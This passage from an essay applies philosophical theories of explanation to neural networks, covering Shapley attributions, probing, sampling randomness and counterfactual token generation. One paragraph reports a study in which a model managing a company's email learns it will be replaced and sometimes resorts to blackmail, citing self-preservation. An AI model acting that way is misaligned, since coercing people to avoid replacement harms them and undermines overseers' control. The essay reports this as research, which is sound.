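Salmon also dropped the requirement of high probability. Suppose a coin toss is truly random, with a 90% probability of heads. Hempel's account lets us explain heads but not tails. Salmon thought that we understand both results equally well, because the toss and the coin's bias are the only factors that affect either. The same facts therefore explain whichever result occurs, which Salmon accepted while admitting that many people would find it odd. On this view, we could explain the third token in the language-model example by citing the scores, the temperature and the resulting probability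 of 9%, provided that we don't count the random number as a further factor, which would raise the probability to 1.

Homogeneous partitions are hard to find outside physics. In the encyclopedia's example, a patient's recovery from an infection depends on the immune system, general health and many other things, so no doctor could list every relevant factor. For a deterministic network the list is easy to make, because only the input varies from run to run. But the homogeneous partition then just groups inputs by their output. We can describe each group in a few words for the loan network, but usually not for a large one. We can then explain an output only by saying that the input is one of those that produce it.

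Relevance also has no direction, so the flagpole problem remains. Savings raise the probability of approval from 75% to 100%, and approval raises the probability of savings from 50% to 67%. As the encyclopedia notes, different causal arrangements can also produce the same statistics. Suppose that postcode matched income for every applicant instead of 90% of them. We could not then tell from past decisions whether a network uses income or postcode. We would have to give it a file that no real applicant has, in which postcode and income don't match.

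Salmon later gave up the idea that statistical relevance explains anything by itself. In *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation*, Woodward describes Salmon's later view, in which statistical relevance provides evidence about causes and the causes provide the explanation.

### Homogeneous partitions inside a network

Räz (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance*, uses Salmon's partitions to explain what networks learn. Statisticians call a summary of some data sufficient for a target if, once we know the summary, the rest of the data does not change the target's probability. The summary is minimal if we could calculate it from any other sufficient summary, so it contains no more information than sufficiency requires. Räz proves that minimal sufficient summaries and homogeneous partitions are equivalent.

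The proof relies on the fact that any summary sorts the possible inputs into groups, one for each value of the summary. If the summary is sufficient, no further division of a group changes the target's probability, so every group is homogeneous. If the summary is also minimal, different groups give the target different probabilities, which was Salmon's other condition. Otherwise, we could merge two groups with the same probability and still have a sufficient summary, so the original would not have been minimal.

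Here the target is usually the fact that the network is meant to predict. Suppose that 90% of applicants with income or savings would repay a loan, and 40% of the others. The score is then a minimal sufficient summary of the file for predicting repayment. The hidden units are also sufficient, but not minimal, because their values, (0, 0), (1, 0) or (2, 1), still distinguish applicants who have both income and savings from those who have only one. On average, the file carries 2.47 bits of information, the hidden layer 1.5 and the score 0.81, so the network discards about two-thirds of the information in the file without making repayment any harder to predict.

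To connect this to real networks, Räz relies on the information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999. It looks for a summary T of an input X that minimises

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y),$$

where Y is the target, I measures how much information one variable carries about another, and β sets how much a bit about the target is worth. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that deep networks approximately solve this problem during training, first fitting the data and then compressing the input.

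Andrew Saxe and colleagues cast doubt on that theory in 2018. They found the compression phase in networks whose units level off at extreme values, but generally not in ReLU networks, and some networks generalised well without compressing. Räz's theorem still holds, since it is pure mathematics, but applying it to trained networks depends on the disputed theory. Even if the theory is right, it explains why a network's layers keep some information and drop the rest, but not what was decisive for one applicant.

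The information a network can discard also depends on the decision somebody wants to make. A bank that only approves or refuses loans can treat applicants with a 90% and a 95% chance of repaying alike, but a bank that sets individual interest rates has to distinguish them. Salmon's partition would separate them in both cases. Sevetlidis (2026) allows for this difference by defining a representation as sufficient if it permits the best possible decisions under a given measure of how bad each error is, and as minimal if it separates only the inputs that require different decisions.

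### Dividing the credit

A partition does not measure how much each factor contributed. Feature attribution methods try to measure this by giving each input feature a number. If we add up the changes that each fact makes to the approval rate on its own, we get too large a total, because the facts overlap and we count the overlap more than once. For our applicant, the changes are 0.25 for income, 0.25 for savings and 0.20 for postcode. They add up to 0.70, but the applicant's score of 1 is only 0.25 above the average score of 0.75.

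Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem in 1953, about how to divide what a group of players wins by working together. In the version for networks, we reveal the features one at a time, credit each with the change in the expected score when we reveal it, and average over every possible order. If N is the set of features and v(S) is the expected score when we know only the features in S, feature i gets

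$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

This number is the feature's Shapley value. It has to be estimated because the number of sets S doubles with every added feature. The best-known software for estimating it is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017.

The value of v(S), like the result of Anchors, depends on how we fill in the features we have not revealed. One option is to draw each of them independently of all other features, including the revealed ones. Knowing only the postcode then leaves the expected score at 0.75, and knowing the income or the savings raises it to 1. Whichever of those two is revealed first gets credit for the whole increase of 0.25. Each is revealed before the other in half of the orders, so income and savings get 0.125 each and postcode gets 0.

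The other option is to average over real applicants who share the features we know. The postcode alone now raises the expected score to 0.95:

| Order | Income | Savings | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income first (two orders) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Savings first (two orders) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Postcode, income, savings | 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Postcode, savings, income | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Average of all six orders | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.067 |

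Both sets of numbers add up to 0.25, and both are correct, but they measure different things. The first set shows which entries in the file the network's score depends on, so it is the one needed to check whether the bank feeds postcodes into its decisions. The second shows which facts about this applicant made a score of 1 more likely, given who applies to this bank. It is more useful for finding out whether approvals differ between rich and poor districts, for whatever reason.

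The second version is closer to the idea of statistical relevance, but unlike Salmon's account, it gives credit to postcode, which income screens off. Postcode's 0.067 comes from the orders in which it precedes both income and savings. The first version avoids this, but it may run the network on combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of employment. Training did nothing to make the network's output for such a file sensible, yet that output still affects the attribution.

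### High scores for features that could not matter

Anyone with a high income scores 1, so savings could not have affected the result for an applicant with a high income, no savings and a prosperous postcode. But with the features drawn independently, income gets 0.375, savings −0.125 and postcode 0. The negative value wrongly suggests that the lack of savings counted against the applicant.

Huang and Marques-Silva collect conflicts of this kind in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They call a feature relevant to an output if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient subset of features. For this applicant, the only such subset is income, so savings are irrelevant in this sense despite their Shapley value.

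A relevant feature can also have a Shapley value of zero. In one of Huang and Marques-Silva's functions, the third feature is a switch. If it is 0, the output equals the first feature, and if it is 1, the output equals the second. When all three features are 1, their Shapley values are 0.125, 0.375 and 0, although the switch and the second feature together form a minimal sufficient subset. Huang and Marques-Silva also give a function of four features in which the only irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value.

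They prove that such functions exist however many features there are, but it is less clear how often these functions occur in practice. For ten yes-or-no features, the proof guarantees that about 2<sup>512</sup> of the 2<sup>1024</sup> possible functions give some irrelevant feature a non-zero value. That is a tiny fraction, although they describe their bounds as loose. The loan network shows that the problem can occur in an ordinary function.

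*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a starker example with two binary features. If the first feature is 1, the output is 1. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 when the second is 0 and 1.5 when the second is 1. Suppose both features are 1. The first feature fixes the output by itself, but its Shapley value is 0. Revealing it before the second feature raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, revealing it after the second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, and the two changes cancel. The second feature gets the full 0.25 difference between the output and its average, even though changing that feature alone would not have altered the output.

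Létoffé and colleagues blame the choice of v rather than Shapley's formula, and propose a new v based on sufficient subsets. A simple version sets v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient and 0 otherwise. Income and savings then get 0.5 each for our original applicant, and income gets 1 for the applicant without savings. These numbers are easier to interpret, but computing them requires checking which sets are sufficient, which is hard for a large network.

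"Refutation" is too strong if a Shapley value is only meant to compare one output with an average. Having no savings does count against an applicant whose income we do not yet know, and −0.125 reflects that. The criticism holds against anyone who reads the value as a guide to what could have changed this particular result, as many people do.

### What follows from an attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what someone can infer from an attribution about how the network would respond to small changes in the input. Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and an average or baseline output. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution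 it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the slope of the output along a straight path from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input.

The theorem concerns tests that use an attribution to decide between two hypotheses, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". For a class of models rich enough to include ordinary neural networks, any such test satisfies

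$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Specificity is the worst-case probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case probability of rejecting it when the second is true. A coin toss does equally well.

The reason is easiest to see with one feature. Suppose a network scores applicants on income alone, with income now varying continuously. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score, so if the score is 0.6 and the average is 0.4, the attribution is 0.2. We can't tell from this whether the score rises or falls with income near this applicant, because we can draw either a rising or a falling curve through the same point and adjust it elsewhere to keep the average at 0.4. The proof extends this construction to many features.

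Attributions might be more reliable on trained networks than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the network's behaviour close to the input, such as taking the slope, sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was near chance on images.

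These results matter because people draw such inferences. One study of eligibility rules for cancer trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the question first, then running the network repeatedly on altered inputs to answer it. They calculate that if the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten features for a small effect, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. For the loan network, eight runs are enough to answer every such question.

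Other critics object that attributions mislead people about the world outside the network. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, discuss what statisticians call suppressors, features that improve a prediction without being associated with its target. Suppose a scale reads too low by a varying amount, and a dial shows that amount. The dial's figure is unrelated to a person's weight, but adding it to the scale's reading gives the weight exactly. A network that predicts weight will therefore use the dial, and SHAP, Integrated Gradients and several other popular methods will assign it importance. Similarly, a doctor who sees age highlighted in a prediction of disease might wrongly conclude that age and the disease are associated, when the network used age only to correct a blood pressure reading.

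Haufe and colleagues are right that an attribution doesn't justify that conclusion. But they want a feature to count as important only if it is associated with the target, and Salmon's account doesn't support a rule that strict. The dial is irrelevant to weight among people in general, but highly relevant among people with the same scale reading. Both a homogeneous partition and any correct description of how the network reached its prediction have to take the dial into account.

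### Finding information that the network does not use

Researchers also look for statistical relevance inside networks. In a method called probing, they record the activations of some units on many inputs, then train a small separate model, the probe, to predict a property of each input from those activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property.

A probe on the loan network would find information about postcode, even though both weights on postcode are zero. When the first hidden unit is 2, the applicant has a high income, so there is a 90% probability that the postcode is prosperous. When the unit is 0, the applicant does not have a high income, and there is a 90% probability that the postcode is not prosperous. When it is 1, the probe does no better than chance. The unit is 2 for a quarter of applicants, 0 for another quarter and 1 for the remaining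 half, so the probe is right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In this case, the information comes from income. A probe can also detect something that the units compute but that doesn't affect the score. A probe on the same unit can detect without error whether an applicant has both income and savings, but the second unit cancels that difference before it reaches the score. A successful probe therefore shows that information is available at some point in the network, but not whether the output depends on it. To find that out, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

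A probe's success may also be partly due to the probe itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang suggested training the same probe on arbitrary labels as a control. If the probe learns those labels nearly as well, its accuracy on the real property is weak evidence about the network.

### Convincing explanations of untrained networks

An untrained network provides another control. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues used this control to test saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image network's output. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and drew the maps again. Maps based on the plain gradient of the output changed a great deal, but those from a popular method called guided backpropagation hardly changed and still traced the outlines of objects. Randomizing the weights removes everything the network learned, so a map that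 hardly changes can't be a good account of what it learned, however sensible it looks.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that the problem is much wider. They write that feature attribution, probing, methods for splitting activations into features, and even causal analyses can all yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a neuroscience experiment that showed a dead salmon in a brain scanner photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because a scan measures so many points that some will pass a statistical test by chance.

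The loan network shows how this can happen with a probe. Suppose that before training, the first unit had random weights of 0.3 for income, 0.5 for savings and 0.9 for postcode, and no bias. Each of the eight possible files would give a different total, so a flexible probe could recover the postcode every time. Training would then have reduced the probe's accuracy from 100% to 70%. A researcher who probed only the trained network might have taken the 70% as a sign that the network had learned to represent postcodes.

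Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state what they are estimating, report how uncertain the estimate is, and test it against specific alternative accounts of what the network computes. They would also ask whether the evidence could ever single out one explanation, because collecting more runs won't help if two explanations fit every run equally well.

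This is sound advice for claims about what a network has learned, but the comparison between a random network and a dead salmon is imperfect. A random network produces outputs that depend on its inputs, while the salmon had no response to explain. An exact Shapley value is as correct for one of those outputs as for a trained network's output. It is a mistake to treat an explanation's plausible appearance as evidence that it is true or that training produced the pattern.

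The same distinction matters when attribution maps from different networks disagree. *Signal or noise?* (2026) trained several networks to classify heart recordings, using the same data but different random starting points. All were accurate, but their attribution maps agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.52. For normal heart rhythm, where only a few parts of the recording should matter, the average was 0.57. This disagreement is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to learn about hearts from the maps, but it is less serious for explaining a single output. Equally accurate networks can rely on different parts of a recording, so two maps that disagree may each be right about their own network.

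## Explaining an output drawn by chance: Jeffrey and Railton, 1969 to 1981

Attributions and probes describe what a network computes from its input, but a chatbot's words also depend on random draws. In the running example, the third token had a probability of only 0.090. Hempel's requirement that the outcome have a high probability rules out any statistical explanation of why that token was drawn. Longer texts usually have far lower probabilities. If every token in a 200-token answer had a probability of one half, the whole answer would have a probability of about 6 × 10<sup>−61</sup>.

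### Chance without high probability

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability, objected to Hempel's requirement in a 1969 essay. Jeffrey thought that we understand a random process by knowing that it is random and what its probabilities are, and that this covers improbable outcomes too, as Salmon also argued. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, quotes Jeffrey's summary that "the explanation is the same no matter what the outcome". Jeffrey was reluctant to say that understanding the process tells us why an improbable outcome occurred, since the only answer to that is "by chance".

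Jeffrey made an exception for outcomes so probable that nobody making a decision would allow for the alternative, and accepted Hempel's kind of argument as an explanation of those. Railton saw no reason for the exception. If a truly random wheel of fortune has 99 red stops and one black one, Hempel's kind of argument can explain why the wheel stopped on red. But the wheel can only reach red by halting at a particular red stop, and the argument can't explain why it halted at that one, because each stop has a probability of just 1%.

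Railton's own example is a uranium-238 nucleus that emits an alpha particle. Such nuclei last 6.5 billion years on average, so the chance that a given one decays in a given year is about 1 in 6.5 billion. In classical physics it could never happen, because the particle has an energy of 4.2 million electronvolts and the barrier around the nucleus is 24.2 million electronvolts high. Quantum mechanics gives the particle a small probability of getting through. Railton's explanation of the decay has four parts:

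- a derivation, from quantum mechanics, of the law that every uranium-238 nucleus has a certain probability of decaying in a period of a given length;
- the fact that this was a uranium-238 nucleus, with no outside radiation disturbing it;
- the conclusion that this nucleus had that probability of decaying in that period;
- a remark in brackets: "and it did".

Railton called this the deductive-nomological-probabilistic model. The first three parts form an ordinary deduction whose conclusion is a probability. The decay appears only in the remark at the end, and does not follow from anything before it. Railton thought this was right, because if we could deduce the decay, it would not have happened by chance.

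The derivation in the first part matters because Railton wanted explanations to describe mechanisms. We can know that storms follow a drop in air pressure without knowing how low pressure causes them. Similarly, someone who has run a chatbot a thousand times may know that the third token comes out in 9% of runs without knowing how the forward pass produces that 9%.

For the third token, Railton's explanation would derive the probability of 0.090 from the text and the parameters, then add that the token came out. Only the derivation draws on the network, and nothing in the network explains why the software picked this token rather than the first.

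A factor can belong in such an explanation even if it made the outcome less likely. Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, imagines a gardener who sprays milkweed with a herbicide. A healthy plant has a 0.9999 probability of surviving the next day, and a sprayed one has a 0.05 probability. If a sprayed plant survives, the spraying is part of the explanation, because the plant's chance of survival was 0.05. Similarly, lowering the temperature setting to 0.5 cuts the third token's probability from 9% to 1.6%. If the model still outputs that token, Railton's explanation has to include the temperature.

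### The ideal explanatory text

Real explanations are much shorter than Railton's model demands. People say that a Geiger counter is clicking because there is uranium in the rock, and leave out the quantum mechanics. Railton answered that each event has an "ideal explanatory text", which contains every cause of the event, every law involved and the derivation of each law, at every level of description. The text would be infinitely long if time had no beginning. Scientists don't try to write all of it, but they want to be able to fill in any part on request. A short remark explains an event to the extent that it reduces our uncertainty about what the ideal text contains.

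This standard counts too many statements as explanatory. Railton admits that "the ideal text has more than a hundred words" would be a slightly explanatory answer to a question about a radioactive decay. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's maker could slightly explain any of its outputs by stating that the model has 405 billion parameters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a text that records everything may contain too much irrelevant detail to be an ideal.

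The idea is still useful for neural networks because it separates two kinds of ignorance. A network's owner can fill in any line of the arithmetic, but for large models researchers can write only fragments of the higher levels, such as what a group of units represents and why training produced it.

### A draw that only looks random

Railton's model applies only to outcomes that are really due to chance. Suppose that 99% of people with glandular fever get swollen glands. If some unknown fact about each patient determines in advance whether their glands will swell, the 99% is only the proportion of patients whose glands were bound to swell. It isn't a law, and it can't support a probabilistic explanation of why a particular patient's glands swelled.

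Chatbots usually face this difficulty because their software gets its random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that computes a long series of random-looking numbers from a starting number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same series. So in each run where the third token has a probability of 0.090, the generator's state makes that token either certain or impossible. By Railton's standard, it is false that each run has a 9% chance of producing it.

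We can explain why one token came out rather than another, although we can't explain why a uranium atom decays at one time rather than another. The third token came out rather than the first because the generator returned 0.93. This explanation passes a test James Woodward has long defended, that an explanation should identify what would have made the outcome different. A draw of 0.5 would have selected the first token. So would a draw of 0.93 if the third token had come first on the line from 0 to 1 and the first had come last. At a temperature of 0.5, as the opening example showed, a draw of 0.93 selects the second token.

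Citing the draw therefore explains the output, but poorly for most purposes. The number 0.93 is unrelated to the meaning of the text, and knowing it doesn't help anyone predict the next answer. It is useful mainly to an engineer who wants to reproduce the run or an investigator checking whether somebody tampered with it.

The probability of 0.090 still has some value too. In his 1981 paper, Railton asks how statistics can help explain processes that are not random, such as the behaviour of a gas in classical physics. He answers that they show how much the outcome depends on the details. Nearly every starting arrangement of the molecules leads the gas to spread out evenly, so the particular arrangement hardly matters. Railton compares this with learning that a world war would have broken out even without the assassination in Sarajevo. Similarly, almost any draw would have produced a token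 with a probability of 0.999, whereas 91% of draws would have produced something other than the third token.

An engineer could also seed the generator from a quantum device. The third token would then have a real chance of about 9%, and Railton's model would apply again, even though the network and the generator had not changed. It seems odd for the right kind of explanation to depend on a component that users never see. One could avoid this by denying that probabilities explain single events, whether or not the seed is quantum.

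### Whether a probability explains an event

Woodward (2025), in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, takes this position. Quantum mechanics explains why a radium atom has a certain probability of decaying, because it shows how that probability would change under other conditions. But the probability does not explain the decay. If it had been higher or lower, the atom might still have decayed or not, so the decay doesn't depend on the probability in the way an explanation requires. Woodward also thinks that the same facts can't explain both an outcome and its opposite, whereas Salmon was prepared to accept that they can.

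Railton's main argument on the other side is that once we derive the probability and note the result, a complete theory has nothing left to add. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* question this step. If an event had no causes and obeyed no laws, there would also be nothing to add, but we would call it inexplicable. Railton can answer that uranium does obey a law, but he agrees that nobody can say why a nucleus decayed instead of surviving. The remaining disagreement is about whether "it had a small chance, and the chance came off" should be called an explanation.

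Others think that the size of the probability matters. Strevens, in *Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?*, argues that physicists have treated large probabilities as explaining better, for example when statistical physics implies that a gas is overwhelmingly likely to fill its container. Woodward replies that physicists can prefer the theory simply because its probabilities are correct. Railton's remarks on gases suggest a simpler account, that large probabilities appeal to us because they indicate that the outcome would still have occurred under almost any change in the details.

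On Woodward's view, chance events can still be explained. Only people with untreated syphilis develop the brain disease paresis, and about a quarter of them do. Syphilis explains why Jones developed paresis, because Jones would not have developed it otherwise. It doesn't explain why Smith, who also has syphilis, didn't develop paresis, even though that was the likelier result.

Some explanations of tokens have this form. Many chatbots discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. Suppose the software discards every token with a probability below 5%, and the third token would have had a probability of 2% without the word "river" in the prompt. Then the third token could not have come out without that word, so the word helps to explain why it did. If the software discards nothing, every token keeps the nonzero probability that softmax gives it, and we can say only that the word made the third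 token more likely.

Salmon's account also needs real chance, and the encyclopedia points out that this excludes his own example of juvenile delinquency. Social scientists usually model delinquency with deterministic equations plus an "error term" that stands for everything they didn't measure. The encyclopedia suggests that such models explain why delinquency is more common in some groups, but not why a particular boy became delinquent. In much the same way, a chatbot's probabilities explain how often an answer appears, except that engineers can measure the missing factor by recording the random draws.

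### Rerunning with the same noise

If we keep the random numbers fixed, we can ask how a particular text would have read if something else had been different. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi and colleagues (2024) start with a model's story about a Captain Lyra and ask how it would have continued had her name been Maeve. If we just changed the name and ran the model again, every later token would be redrawn, and we couldn't tell whether the name or the new draws had changed the plot.

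Their method uses a different way of sampling, called the Gumbel-max trick. For each token i, the software takes a random number u<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1, converts it into noise g<sub>i</sub>, adds the noise to the token's score s<sub>i</sub>, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i), \qquad \text{token} = \arg\max_i\,(s_i + g_i).$$

This picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. With random numbers of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.95, for example, the noise is −0.19, 0.09 and 2.97. Adding the scores 2, 1 and 0 gives 1.81, 1.09 and 2.97, so the third token is picked. At a temperature of 0.5 the scores double, the totals become 3.81, 2.09 and 2.97, and the first token is picked.

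Often we have the text but not the noise. The software then samples noise from the values that would have produced that text, makes the change and runs the model again. Chatzi and colleagues tried this with two open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, and found that it takes little more memory than ordinary generation. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to changes inside the network. They ask how a sentence would have read if the model had first been edited, for example to change a stored fact. By comparing the two versions of each sentence, they found that common editing methods also alter text that should have stayed the same.

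The probabilities alone don't determine the answer to such a question, however. Suppose we know only that the third token came out at a temperature of 1, and we ask what the same noise would have given at 0.5:

| Result at temperature 0.5 | New draw | Same noise, line from 0 to 1 | Same noise, Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 86.7% | 0% | 78.9% |
| Second token | 11.7% | 82.4% | 3.5% |
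| Third token | 1.6% | 17.6% | 17.6% |

Both sampling methods give the same probabilities on ordinary runs, so no number of ordinary runs could show which one a chatbot uses. But under one method the second token would probably have replaced the third, while under the other the first would have. Chatzi and colleagues prefer Gumbel-max because it has a property called counterfactual stability. If token A was sampled when its probability was 0.6 and B's was 0.4, raising A's probability to 0.7 can't change the result to B. In general, the result can only switch to a token whose probability has grown by a larger factor than the original token's.

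Preferring stability is reasonable when nobody knows how the sampling worked. But if the chatbot used the line from 0 to 1, the Gumbel-max answer is false of that run. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) also criticizes the Gumbel-max method for always making the original token more likely than a new draw would. In the table, the third token's probability rises from 1.6% to 17.6%. The method can therefore keep an old word in a new context where it no longer fits, so the paper proposes comparing the meanings of a model's actions instead of their exact words.

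### Different answers at temperature zero

The same prompt can give different answers even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the token with the highest score and chance should play no part. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab investigated why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight as "New York City".

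The cause was rounding. A computer rounds the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can affect its total. If we add 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtract 10<sup>20</sup>, the computer returns 0, but if we subtract 10<sup>20</sup> from itself and then add 0.1, it returns 0.1. Servers process users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. This changes the scores very slightly, which is enough to reverse a near tie. When He and colleagues rewrote the code so that the order no longer depended on the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, though generation was slower.

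The formula for a forward pass still has only one result for each input. But a full explanation of why one user read "New York City" would have to include how many other people were using the server at the time. That number is as irrelevant to Feynman as a draw of 0.93, and companies are less likely to record it than the draw.

### Finding where answers diverge

Some researchers run a model repeatedly from different points in an answer to find out which tokens mattered. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow and colleagues (2024) take one complete answer and, at each token, note the most probable alternatives. They have the model write many continuations from each alternative, record how these end, and weight the endings by the probabilities of the tokens that led to them. A "forking token" is one where a different choice would have led to a very different result.

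Suppose the three tokens in our example begin the answer to a yes-or-no question. After the first token, 90% of continuations end in "yes", after the second 80%, and after the third only 10%. Before the draw, the probability of "yes" is

$$0.665 \times 0.9 + 0.245 \times 0.8 + 0.090 \times 0.1 \approx 0.80.$$

Once the third token appears, the probability of "yes" falls to 0.10. If the answer ends in "no", that draw is mostly responsible. Bigelow and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on seven tasks and found many forking tokens, including some punctuation marks, which a reader looking for the decisive word would be unlikely to check.

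Uzay Macar, Paul Bogdan and colleagues did the same with whole sentences in *Thought Branches* (2025), which studies models that write out their reasoning before they act. In one test, a model managing a company's email learns that an executive plans to replace it, and sometimes resorts to blackmail. Its reasoning often mentions self-preservation, but when the researchers had the model rewrite those sentences and continue from there, the rate of blackmail changed little. They also found that a model often restates a deleted idea a few sentences later, so deleting a sentence once can make it look less important than it is.

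These experiments measure how a token or sentence changes the probabilities of what follows. They resample everything after the change, so they don't show how this particular text would have continued with the same random noise. For most purposes this is an advantage, because the result doesn't depend on the sampling method.

### What to explain about a long answer

Imagine that the refused loan applicant asks a chatbot for advice. The chatbot usually suggests building up savings, but in 3% of runs it recommends a payday loan at a ruinous interest rate, and this applicant gets that recommendation. The prompt, the parameters and the settings explain facts about the distribution of answers, such as the 3% rate and the fact that a certain early token makes the bad advice much more likely. They don't fully explain why this applicant received the bad advice, which is a fact about a single text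 and also depends on the draw. The exact wording depends on hundreds of further draws, which few people would want explained.

A complaint about the advice may concern either fact. The applicant wants to know why they got that advice, and part of the answer is bad luck. The developer can't change a past draw, but can change the model so that it recommends payday loans less often.

Nobody can tell from one text which of its features would appear in almost every answer and which appeared by chance. Finding out requires rerunning the model, often many times. Even if 3% of answers contained bad advice, about one in 20 batches of 100 reruns would contain none.

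## Answering one person's question: van Fraassen and after, from 1980

Railton's ideal explanatory text for an event is the same whoever asks about it. But the philosopher Bas van Fraassen thought a theory of explanation should start with the person asking. *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (van Fraassen, 1980) defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question and then works out what such a question consists of. In his theory, Hempel's high probabilities and Salmon's relevant factors become ways of judging how good an answer is.

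### The parts of a why-question

Van Fraassen writes a why-question as

$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle.$$

P<sub>k</sub> is the topic, the statement that somebody wants explained. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. R is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of fact counts as a reason. People rarely state X or R, so the listener has to work them out from context.

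The question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why he ate it rather than a pear, and the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. It can also mean why he ate it rather than refuse it, which calls for a motive. The relevance relation can vary too. The answer to why blood circulates may be that the heart pumps it or that the body's tissues need oxygen, depending on whether the questioner wants a cause or a function.

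Suppose an applicant has no income or savings and comes from a district that is not prosperous (A = B = C = 0). The bank refuses the loan, and the applicant asks why. The topic is the refusal and the alternative is approval, but R is still unspecified. Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* reports six things that, according to the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, an explanation of an AI system can address: the rationale for a decision, who is responsible for the system, what data it used, its fairness, its safety and performance, and its effects on society. Each gives the applicant's question a different R.

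An answer has the form "P<sub>k</sub>, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Someone who gives this answer claims that the topic P<sub>k</sub> is true, the alternatives in X are false, and A is true. The word "because" adds only that A is the kind of fact the questioner asked for. The answer doesn't have to include a law.

A question can also rest on a mistake. A question arises only if the people talking already accept that the topic is true and the alternatives are false, and nothing they accept rules out every possible answer. "Why did my postcode count against me?" doesn't arise for anyone who knows that the bank's network ignores postcodes, so the right response is to correct the applicant.

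Similarly, it is a mistake to ask why the third token came out rather than the first and accept only facts about the network as an answer, because only the random draw explains the difference.

Van Fraassen thought that this theory solved the flagpole problem, and told a story to show how. A guest at a French country house asks why a tower casts such a long shadow. The host replies that the tower is 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 years old when he built it. That night a maid tells the guest that the host had killed a woman he loved, and made the tower high enough for its shadow to cover the terrace where he first declared his love. If the maid is right, the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower.

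The story is less convincing than it looks, because the host's wish for a long shadow explains the tower's height, and he had that wish before he built the tower. Similarly, people might open savings accounts because the bank approves savers. The bank's policy would then explain why an applicant has savings, but the applicant's later approval would not.

### Whether anything can explain anything

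Van Fraassen was less confident about how to judge answers, but proposed three tests. We ask how likely an answer A is to be true, how far A favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether another answer does better or makes A irrelevant. The second test, like Hempel's maximal specificity, requires us to set aside our knowledge of the outcome. He admitted that neither he nor anyone else could say much about what other knowledge to set aside.

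An answer can favour a topic even while making it less probable. In one of van Fraassen's examples, an outcome is initially one of the ten most probable, each with a probability of 0.099. The answer lowers its probability to 0.090 but lowers the other nine much further. Similarly, a word in a prompt could make a token slightly less probable and yet the clear favourite.

In *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1997, first published in 1987), Salmon and Kitcher object that the theory puts too few limits on R. If any relation between statements can serve as R, then for almost any two truths there is a context in which one explains the other. If van Fraassen does limit R, they argue, the traditional problems of explanation return.

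The case of the refused applicant shows that the tests don't remove this difficulty. If R admits only facts about where people live, one possible answer is "because you don't live in a prosperous district". It is true, and it favours refusal, since the bank refuses 45% of applicants who don't live in one and 25% of applicants overall. Income would screen it off, but van Fraassen lets one answer defeat another in this way only if both answer the same question, and income is not a fact about where someone lives. The answer therefore passes all three tests, even though the network ignores the postcode.

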